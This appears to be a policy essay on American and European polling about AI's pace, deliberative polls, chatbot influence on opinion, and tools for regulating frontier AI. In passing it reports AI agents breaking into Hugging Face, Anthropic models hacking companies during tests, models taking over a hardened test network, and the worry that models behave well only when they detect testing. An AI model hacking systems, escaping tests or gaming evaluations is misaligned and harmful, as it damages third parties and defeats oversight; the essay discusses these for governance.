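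In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the speed of AI's development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar figures from February, when 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure.

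The share barely moved between those two polls, even though in that time the US government took two models offline, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei called for a slowdown. But comparisons between pollsters are rough. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Even one pollster's results can vary. YouGov (2026) recorded 71% in early May and 65% three weeks later, on a similar question.

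The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from polls that repeat a question over several years. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). Such polls are rare, and Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* calls on governments and research institutions to fund more of them.

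Republicans may have become less worried about the speed of AI development since Trump came out against a slowdown. Around the start of June, 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing "too quickly", close to the 71% of Democrats who said so. In the September poll, only about half of Republicans said this, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Such a shift would not be surprising, because people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, but the two polls differ in too many ways to prove that it happened.

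Concern extends beyond the United States. In September the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that 45% to 51% wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). In several of the countries, more people would accept falling behind other countries than would not, if their own country developed AI more safely.

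All six countries are rich and Western. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This is compatible with the Politico result, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down, but it is a reason not to assume the six countries represent the world.

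### What a change of wording does

Pollsters have put the choice about AI's pace to Americans in very different ways.

| Pollster and dates | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% speed up |
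| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Support or oppose slowing AGI until its risks are better understood | 83% support |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Positions on advanced AI, including an immediate pause until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds for the pause |
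| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow down, or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If a pollster draws n people at random and half of them choose an answer, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n).

Politico's American sample of 2,064 people has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). Fathom's 83% is 35 points above Politico's 48%.

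Much of the difference comes from the answers each poll offered. Politico's respondents could say that AI was already advanced enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. They had no middle option. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة* (2026) gives the results for the last two. If the two samples held the same opinions, everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would have told Politico "pause", and the 19% who wanted the current pace or a faster one would have said "continue". To produce Politico's totals, the 47% who told Quinnipiac they wanted to slow down would have to divide into about 18 points for pausing and 12 for continuing, with most of the rest saying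 they didn't know.

The largest group of Americans probably wants something between halting AI development and letting it continue as it is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month, likewise found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most preferred to slow it down. Campaigners who cite the 48% as support for a halt are counting people who would have chosen a milder option if they could.

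Who is behind a poll question also matters. Bryson Gillette worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its poll found about twice as much support for a pause as Quinnipiac did for a stop. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a good-sized sample of 2,000 adults, so the difference probably has more to do with the answer choices than with who answered. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), also favours caution. Fox News has no such agenda on AI, but the careful option in its *Voters say go slow on AI development* came with no drawback, which made it easy to choose.

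### Costs that people accept and costs they don't

Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, tested how people's answers change when a question mentions a trade-off. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes the method. Pollsters asked 2,036 people online to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI, then to rate them again with a trade-off attached, and finally to choose between pairs of principles that conflict.

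Support for safeguards remained high even when questions mentioned some drawbacks. Fathom's *AI Governance*, published in April, found that 86% considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% considered it important to hold companies accountable even if that exposed them to lawsuits. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

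A loss of national control mattered much more. Although 83% supported slowing AGI, only 47% supported international cooperation to manage the slowdown, and 34% did so when told that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. But when Fathom asked the same people to choose between international coordination and full American control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose American control. Supporters and opponents of a treaty can therefore both find a figure to quote, but the 34% comes from asking people to accept a loss, and the 49% from asking them to choose between two things they might want.

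These results suggest that Americans readily accept burdens on AI companies but are much less willing to accept burdens on the country. Nobody has to give up anything personally in either case. Even if Eisman, the investor who thinks a complete halt would cause a recession, is wrong, it would be useful to know how many of the 83% would still want a slowdown if it meant losing their job or waiting longer for treatment for a disease they had.

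Mentioning China doesn't always reduce support for restraint. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in September 2023 the AI Policy Institute presented 1,118 people with five wordings of the argument that it is better for America to lead than China, and most rejected every one. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 69% said competing with China was important, but 81% put safety ahead of innovation, as 최 reported in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"* (2026). CBS News also found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China does.

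The two wishes may be compatible. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, American companies could slow down somewhat and keep most of their lead. The wishes would conflict in a long halt unless China stopped too. A poll can't show how many respondents had distinguished a modest slowdown from a long halt.

Cooperation is also more popular when the partners are allies. Gallup found majority support for developing AI with allies, and only 19% of Republicans preferred that the country work alone. But in Fathom's survey, Republicans were the only group to prefer national control to international coordination. "Allies" presumably doesn't include China, which would have to join any agreement to slow down. Still, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that many Americans who see AI as a national contest also trust international bodies to oversee it,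 so a treaty would start with some public support.

### How much an answer means

The same problem affects questions about danger. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 63% of Politico's American sample said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports a survey that asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9% to 16% in each country included AI or robots, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war.

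Both results may be accurate. A person could think that AI poses a moderate risk and that three other things pose bigger risks. "Moderate" is also imprecise. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, like the median AI researcher, might call it moderate because the outcome would be terrible, or low because it probably won't happen. The polls are good evidence that many people are worried, but they don't show whether the public agrees with Irving or with the superforecasters.

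Answers to questions about trust are just as sensitive to wording. In Fathom (2026), 61% trusted technology companies to lead the transition to AI, and 71% trusted independent experts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The break-in at Hugging Face between the two surveys may explain some of the difference, but people also think of different things when they hear "technology companies" and "leaders of AI companies". Fathom promotes a system in which independent organisations would verify AI products, so it benefits from the high figure for independent experts.

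Some people express opinions on matters they have never considered. In the late 1970s George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, and about a third gave a view. Most people have heard of AI, but before a pollster asks them, few will have thought about whether an international body should control its pace.

Using AI doesn't necessarily teach people much about it. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026, and one of them concluded in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The sample wasn't random, and a single survey can't show that use increased either confidence or knowledge. The result is still plausible, because someone can write emails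 with a chatbot every day without learning how its developers trained it or what their next model might do.

Some answers in the Fox News poll also seem inconsistent. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than others to want a careful approach, but they also leaned towards letting the technology industry monitor itself. Perhaps they trust politicians even less. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, although 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate it. People can reasonably want a regulator while having little faith in the politicians who would appoint it.

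Non-experts seem better able to judge questions that concern their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He knows that work better than most AI researchers do. He mentioned *The Terminator* when discussing whether people could lose control of AI, and said he didn't know how it would turn out.

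### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had the time and means to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample of people and give them a balanced briefing. The participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the original survey questions again. They don't have to agree, unlike the members of many citizens' assemblies, who write joint recommendations.

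A good deliberative poll also has a control group, which answers the questions both times but doesn't take part in between. Imagine that support for a law rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. The deliberation then accounts for about

(60 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 6 points,

and something else, such as the news, accounts for the other four. For AI this precaution is particularly important, because a company might withdraw a model or announce a breakthrough during the very week of the event.

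People's opinions can change a great deal after study and discussion. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 Americans to Texas for a long weekend, in a project called America in One Room. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Participants in such events also tend to answer factual questions about the subject better afterwards, according to the review of research in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026).

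The participants showed signs of a particular kind of competence, absorbing unfamiliar material and revising opinions that their own party encouraged them to hold. Nobody can show that the revised opinions were correct, because there is no definitive standard for judging opinions on immigration policy. The measured rise in factual knowledge also depends on which facts the organisers chose to test.

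### What citizens have deliberated about

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which Fishkin directs, held an American deliberative poll on AI in October 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on AI and consumers, which deals with software that makes or guides decisions about people. A landlord might use such software to choose tenants, or an employer to sort job applications. Participants considered what rights the people affected should have, and how to divide legal responsibility between the company that builds a system and the one that uses it.

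With groups of this size, the organisers could detect only fairly large effects. If they simply compared the participants' answers at the end with those of the control group, a national difference would have to exceed about

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 202 + 0.25 ÷ 273) ≈ 9 points

before they could rule out chance with the usual confidence. For Colorado the figure is 18 points. They can do better by measuring how much each person changed, but a law that gained three or four points of support in Colorado would probably escape notice.

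Stanford's forums with Meta dealt with how chatbots should behave. The first, in 2023, had 393 participants in the United States and others in Brazil, Germany and Spain. Hewitt and colleagues reproduce many of the questions, including whether a chatbot that tells jokes should be allowed to offend people, whether it may use someone's past conversations to improve its answers and must tell them, and whether it should cite only peer-reviewed science and major news outlets. Meta reported that most participants in each country would accept a chatbot that seemed human as long as its users knew what it was. A later forum asked people in five other countries, including India and Nigeria, about AI agents.

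These are sensible questions to put to ordinary people, who use the chatbots, but they are also the questions a company would choose if it had already decided to build the product. Neither Stanford's national poll nor the first Meta forum included a question about whether anyone should slow the development of frontier models, or how much risk the public would accept in return for faster progress.

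During its presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government asked citizens a broader question. In early 2024, 60 people drawn by lot spent three weekends discussing what place AI should have in Europe, and wrote down their hopes and conditions. This is closer to a debate about the direction of AI, although a general vision doesn't commit anyone to a view on the trade-offs in Fathom's survey. The panel's joint report gives its members' conclusions, but there was no comparison with a control group, so readers can't tell how far the weekends changed their minds.

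A small assembly is even less suited to measuring opinion. In November 2025 EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly with 40 members. A random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 could come from an evenly divided country. An assembly can still produce good reasons for a policy, which is often its purpose, but nobody should report its vote as the view of the nation.

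### Who chooses the experts

The organisers of a deliberative poll have to decide which facts and experts the participants will encounter. Hewitt and colleagues think deliberative polling is a good standard for how people should form opinions, but they accept that nobody can choose those facts and experts from a neutral position.

Frontier AI would be an especially hard subject to brief people on. Suppose the organisers invited Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at 50%, and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38%. Participants might conclude that expert opinion is evenly split, or that the answer lies halfway, at about 25%. Most surveyed researchers would disagree with both conclusions. But allotting time in proportion to the number of experts on each side could also mislead participants, because many of those experts may have taken their views from one another.

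To test how much the experts and briefing influence participants, organisers could run the same event twice, with a different team choosing the experts and writing the briefing each time. If both groups' views moved in the same direction, the choice of material probably wouldn't explain the change. This would double the cost, but the extra expense is small compared with the stakes. The organisers could also let critics of a proposal write the case against it, and publish the briefing in advance so that outsiders can object to it.

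The results also depend on who attends. Organisers can invite people at random, but attending takes a weekend, and people who already care about AI are more likely to accept. Weighting the sample by age, education and party corrects for this only if the people in each group who accept think like those who decline.

The effects may also fade once participants go home to their usual newspapers and friends, though some evidence suggests they can last. About a year after America in One Room, Fishkin and his colleagues found that participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote. But those participants had spent several days together, and many AI events are shorter or take place online.

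The facts about AI may change before people's opinions do. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their study because too much had happened since the last deliberative poll on it, and they expect AI questions to go out of date quickly. Americans who deliberated in October 2025 had never heard of a model breaking out of a test and hacking another company. Governments that want informed public opinion on AI would have to ask for it regularly, though they might not act on it.

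### When people discuss the question with an AI

Many people will ask a chatbot what to think about AI policy. Hewitt and colleagues studied whether such conversations change people's views in the same way as deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans through a website that pays research participants. Each person gave opinions on several policy proposals before and after talking to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

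The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so Hewitt and colleagues could compare how far average opinion on each one had moved after deliberation with how far it moved after a chat. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the chats as well. The pattern was statistically significant for both ordinary political issues and questions about chatbots, and it didn't appear among the people who had talked about travel.

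The conversations lasted only ten minutes on average, yet 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical answer moved by 0.94 points on political issues and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These figures include movement in both directions, and some of it is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice.

In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chats it was almost unchanged. Individual opinions spread out slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the difference arises because chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that people become more moderate when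 they meet somebody who disagrees with them, and a chatbot can't replace that meeting.

It would be reassuring if all six models had the same influence, because then no single company could steer opinion by changing its own. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences. But they divided the participants among six models and twelve topics, which left about

4,088 × 0.75 ÷ 72 ≈ 43

people discussing each topic with each model. A company's model could have had a moderate slant on one issue without the experiment detecting it. Participants' own impressions wouldn't have helped much either. They rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the other models, but it moved their opinions about as much.

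The researchers also didn't tell the models to win an argument, and in earlier experiments, models told to persuade people had a larger effect. The six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind today's best. The study is therefore decent evidence that an ordinary chat about tax or voting reform did people no obvious harm in 2025, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot whose owner wants a particular answer.

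Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about chatbots, and these were the Meta forum's questions about jokes, sources and personal data. None was about whether developers should pause or slow their work on frontier models. The companies behind the chatbots have more to lose from that policy than from any other, so it would be the most useful one to test next.

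## How lawmakers can act on technical matters they do not master

Even a government that knew exactly what its citizens wanted from AI would have to write rules about technology that few of its members understand. Legislators have the same problem with medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. They cope by asking specialists for advice, paying for tests, and writing rules that leave most of the technical work to others.

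### Advice for legislatures

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies. When a committee asked for a study, a board of six Democrats and six Republicans decided whether to go ahead. OTA's staff recruited a panel of outside specialists and interested parties, wrote a report, and sent drafts to critics. The report set out Congress's options and their likely results but didn't recommend one.

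In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely on federal employees, a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether they worked. OTA found some evidence that they beat chance in criminal investigations, but very little that they could screen a workforce. Even if a test is right 90% of the time, using it on 1,000 employees of whom 10 are dishonest will flag 9 of the dishonest ones and 99 honest ones. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. Its members could decide whether it was acceptable to treat that many honest people as liars without understanding how the machines measured sweat.

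OTA's big studies often took more than a year, and the office depended on the goodwill of the politicians it informed. Some Republicans had resented it ever since it questioned Reagan's plan for missile defence in space, and in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding.

A bill introduced in October 2026 would revive Congress's technology office. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The office would also publish how many requests it had completed for each party. These changes address complaints about speed and bias, but FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that earlier bills failed and that this one specifies no funding. The most recent funding request was for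 $6 million. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about eight times as much, $48.5 million, on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, though not all of it concerned AI.

Since 1990, a research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's technology assessment office under contract, while a committee of members chooses the subjects. The office's 2011 study of a long power cut traced how water, telephones, fuel supplies and hospitals would begin to fail within days. The contract gives the researchers some distance from party politics, but members don't have to act on the findings. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mostly writes short briefings, which help a member follow a debate but can't settle a serious dispute between experts.

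For AI, the closest equivalent to an international OTA is the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, leads a group of more than 100 experts who summarise the research. Governments nominate advisers to comment on drafts. Like OTA, the group doesn't recommend policies. A legislator who opened the 2026 edition in December would find a good account of what experts agreed and disagreed about, but nothing on the Hugging Face break-in or any model released after the winter. The group issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to reduce this delay.

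### How a test result reaches a minister

When a technology changes this quickly, someone has to keep measuring it. AISI does this inside the British government, and METR does it as a non-profit. Both depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which can limit what they publish. When METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company removed much of the best evidence before publication.

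AISI's December 2026 test is an example of how a technical result can be made useful to a minister. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted way in. The AI models being tested started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

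A dozen runs are enough to say something definite about this network. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², which is below 5% unless p is at least

0.05^(1 ÷ 12) ≈ 78%.

The result is much weaker evidence about a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching for intruders, and a setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into. But a skilled person guiding the models might have done even better.

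The models in the test had to steal a password hash. A minister can't do much with that result, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, turned it into advice that a hospital manager can act on without knowing how the attack worked. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models to catch up during 2027. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to repair flaws within hours instead of days. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports Haigh's warning that the test didn't show a model could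 evade a capable security team.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saw the test findings before AISI published them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He also received a four-page briefing on the wider risks, AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and read its conclusion to MPs on 30 November. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries. Besides the test, he was responding to an attack that had just taken some of the benefits ministry's services offline, and that he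 said AI had assisted.

Government statements can leave out important qualifications. The press release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omitted the words "highly uncertain". In April, after AISI tested an earlier model, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told companies in *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. The two ministers didn't say what was doubling. AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, and calls such measures inexact predictors of performance. But the ministers asked only for precautions that would be worth taking even if the estimate was wrong, such as discussing cybersecurity at board level and signing up for free warnings. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, then wrote to tell operators of essential services that Ofcom would check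 on their progress.

### A conditional rule from trigger to consequence

Burnham had to decide what to do after he saw the result. Lawmakers can also decide beforehand, with a conditional rule that sets out what happens if a model fails a test. With such a rule, they don't have to study each new model, and a company with a valuable product waiting for release will find it harder to talk them out of acting.

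OpenAI has such a rule for itself. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out this level of ability, so it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said that staff couldn't use the model internally until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

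Acting on "cannot rule out" is a cautious choice, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran many of the tests, and decided when the remedy was good enough. A law could give these jobs to different people. For example, if a model with its safeguards off took over a hardened test network even once, the law could bar its developer from selling it until independent testers found that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse.

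| Step | Who acts | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm to prevent, and which mistake is worse | Legislature | What an attack would do to hospitals and banks |
| Build the network and set the number of runs | Testing agency | Network security and statistics |
| Submit the model before sale | Developer | Which models the law covers |
| Run the test | Testing agency | How to get the model's best performance |
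| Compare the result with the trigger and stop the sale | Official | How to read the result and the law |
| Test the safeguards | Independent testers | How attackers get round them |
| Hear an appeal | Court | Whether everyone followed the procedure |

GPT-6 Astra would have triggered this rule on its first run. The official who stopped the sale wouldn't have needed to know anything about networks. The model would then also have failed the second test if independent testers had got the same 91.5% as OpenAI.

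Some details that look technical, such as the number of test runs, still deserve a legislator's attention. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of not triggering the rule in 12 runs. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 a run, 30 runs would cost about $13,000, which is very little for this much extra certainty.

The 99% standard also needs a closer look, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had a separate 8.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, eight attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

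1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may notice them and close the account. But legislators should say whether the standard applies to a single request or to a persistent attacker.

Testers can also mean different things by "hardened." *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its September tests. In December, AISI reported that the same model had taken over its hardened network 11 times out of 11. The targets were different, and a mistake in AISI's setup had helped the model. If the law let developers choose their tester, they would choose one whose targets their model couldn't break into, so the law should name the tester or say who appoints it.

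*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would apply conditional rules to a wider range of dangers. Government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that developers followed the safeguards.

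### Making developers prove safety, pay for harm or report it

Tests catch only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. When a regulator requires a safety case, the developer has to find the dangers and argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. It may not operate the system until the regulator accepts the argument. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The developer of a frontier model might argue that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it can but the safeguards would prevent one. Since December, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that Astra can't carry out such an attack.

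A non-expert can follow the structure of a safety case and ask what would make each claim false. But a safety case can seem sound even when the system is dangerous. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and had missed serious dangers. A regulator therefore needs experts who will try to prove the developer wrong.

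Lawmakers need still less technical knowledge to write liability rules. They can make developers pay for certain kinds of harm and leave the courts to work out the details. If developers must also buy insurance, insurers have a reason to learn the technical details that lawmakers don't know. For example, steam boilers often exploded in the 19th century. Starting in 1866, an insurance company in Hartford, Connecticut, inspected boilers before covering them. States didn't write detailed boiler codes until decades later.

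This works best when accidents are common and affordable. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is only

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.

If an AI developer can pay for only about a hundredth of the damage it might cause, the threat of being sued gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent that damage. Insurance may not fill the gap. In 1957, when private insurers wouldn't fully cover a major reactor accident, Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability.

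Reporting duties give officials information they wouldn't know to ask for. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not its competitors'. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and 92 people died. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly.

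AI developers could learn from one another in the same way. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face revealed its break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, the British government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Few countries have got further. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, examined 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

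A company may be tempted not to report incidents unless the penalty is large. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft American bill from June that would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules on audits and incident reports. Anthropic's revenue is about $186 million a day, so the largest fine would take about half a per cent of it.

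Employees can reveal what a company hides if the law protects them. A 2025 California law forbids AI developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers people whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has less protection.

### Borrowed experts, late tests and secret standards

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) observes that officials who don't understand AI tend to lean on the academics and executives who developed it or invested in it. For instance, Nvidia's engineers know a great deal about the chips whose export Congress wants to restrict, but their employer's income depends on what Congress decides. Ignoring them would be foolish, because few other people know as much, but letting them make the decision is more dangerous. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification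 work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The revived OTA would have a mild form of this problem, since it could borrow scientists from industry for up to a year. The bill has safeguards against conflicts of interest, but a scientist who expects to return to Google, for example, may still hesitate to offend the company. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. Under this proposal, companies could still explain how their models work, but they wouldn't decide what was safe enough.

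Independent testers have trouble keeping up. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of

2^(5 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.4

while engineers spend five months building a test. Once every new model passes, the test can't show which is the most dangerous. This is another reason to let an agency update the test, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

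Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a model can gain dangerous abilities when people connect it to new tools or train it further. A model might also behave well during a test only because it detects that it is being tested. The Centre concludes that governments should rule out some kinds of system before anyone builds them. That avoids the problem of testing too late, but lawmakers would have to predict which designs were dangerous, which takes more expertise than judging a finished model.

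In the United States, outsiders have had trouble finding out what the government's AI tests are. An executive order in June directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring frontier models. In July the White House gave the AI companies under review a draft of its testing standards and asked for their comments. The public hadn't seen a draft by the end of the month, so the companies' critics couldn't ask for changes. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass them. Exam boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. The government could likewise publish what it measures, who does the testing, and what happens to a model that fails.

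### Consultations that change little

Governments often invite public comment before making a rule. Officials publish a document with questions, collect the replies, and are supposed to explain what they changed as a result. Aaronson and Moreno studied three such consultations on AI, held in the United States, Colombia and Australia in 2023 and 2024.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
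| Subject | Open-weight models | Plan for ethical use of AI | Responsible AI |
| Time to reply | 5 weeks | 9 days | 9 weeks |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% |
| Visible result | None documented | Few visible changes | Temporary expert group |

About one American in a million replied to the US consultation, which asked 9 main questions and 52 further ones. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after its consultation closed. The ministry said comments had improved the plan, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content. Australia did best. It held a town hall meeting and a series of round tables, and published a report that linked concerns to planned measures. Even so, Aaronson and Moreno don't rate any of the three governments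 as responsive.

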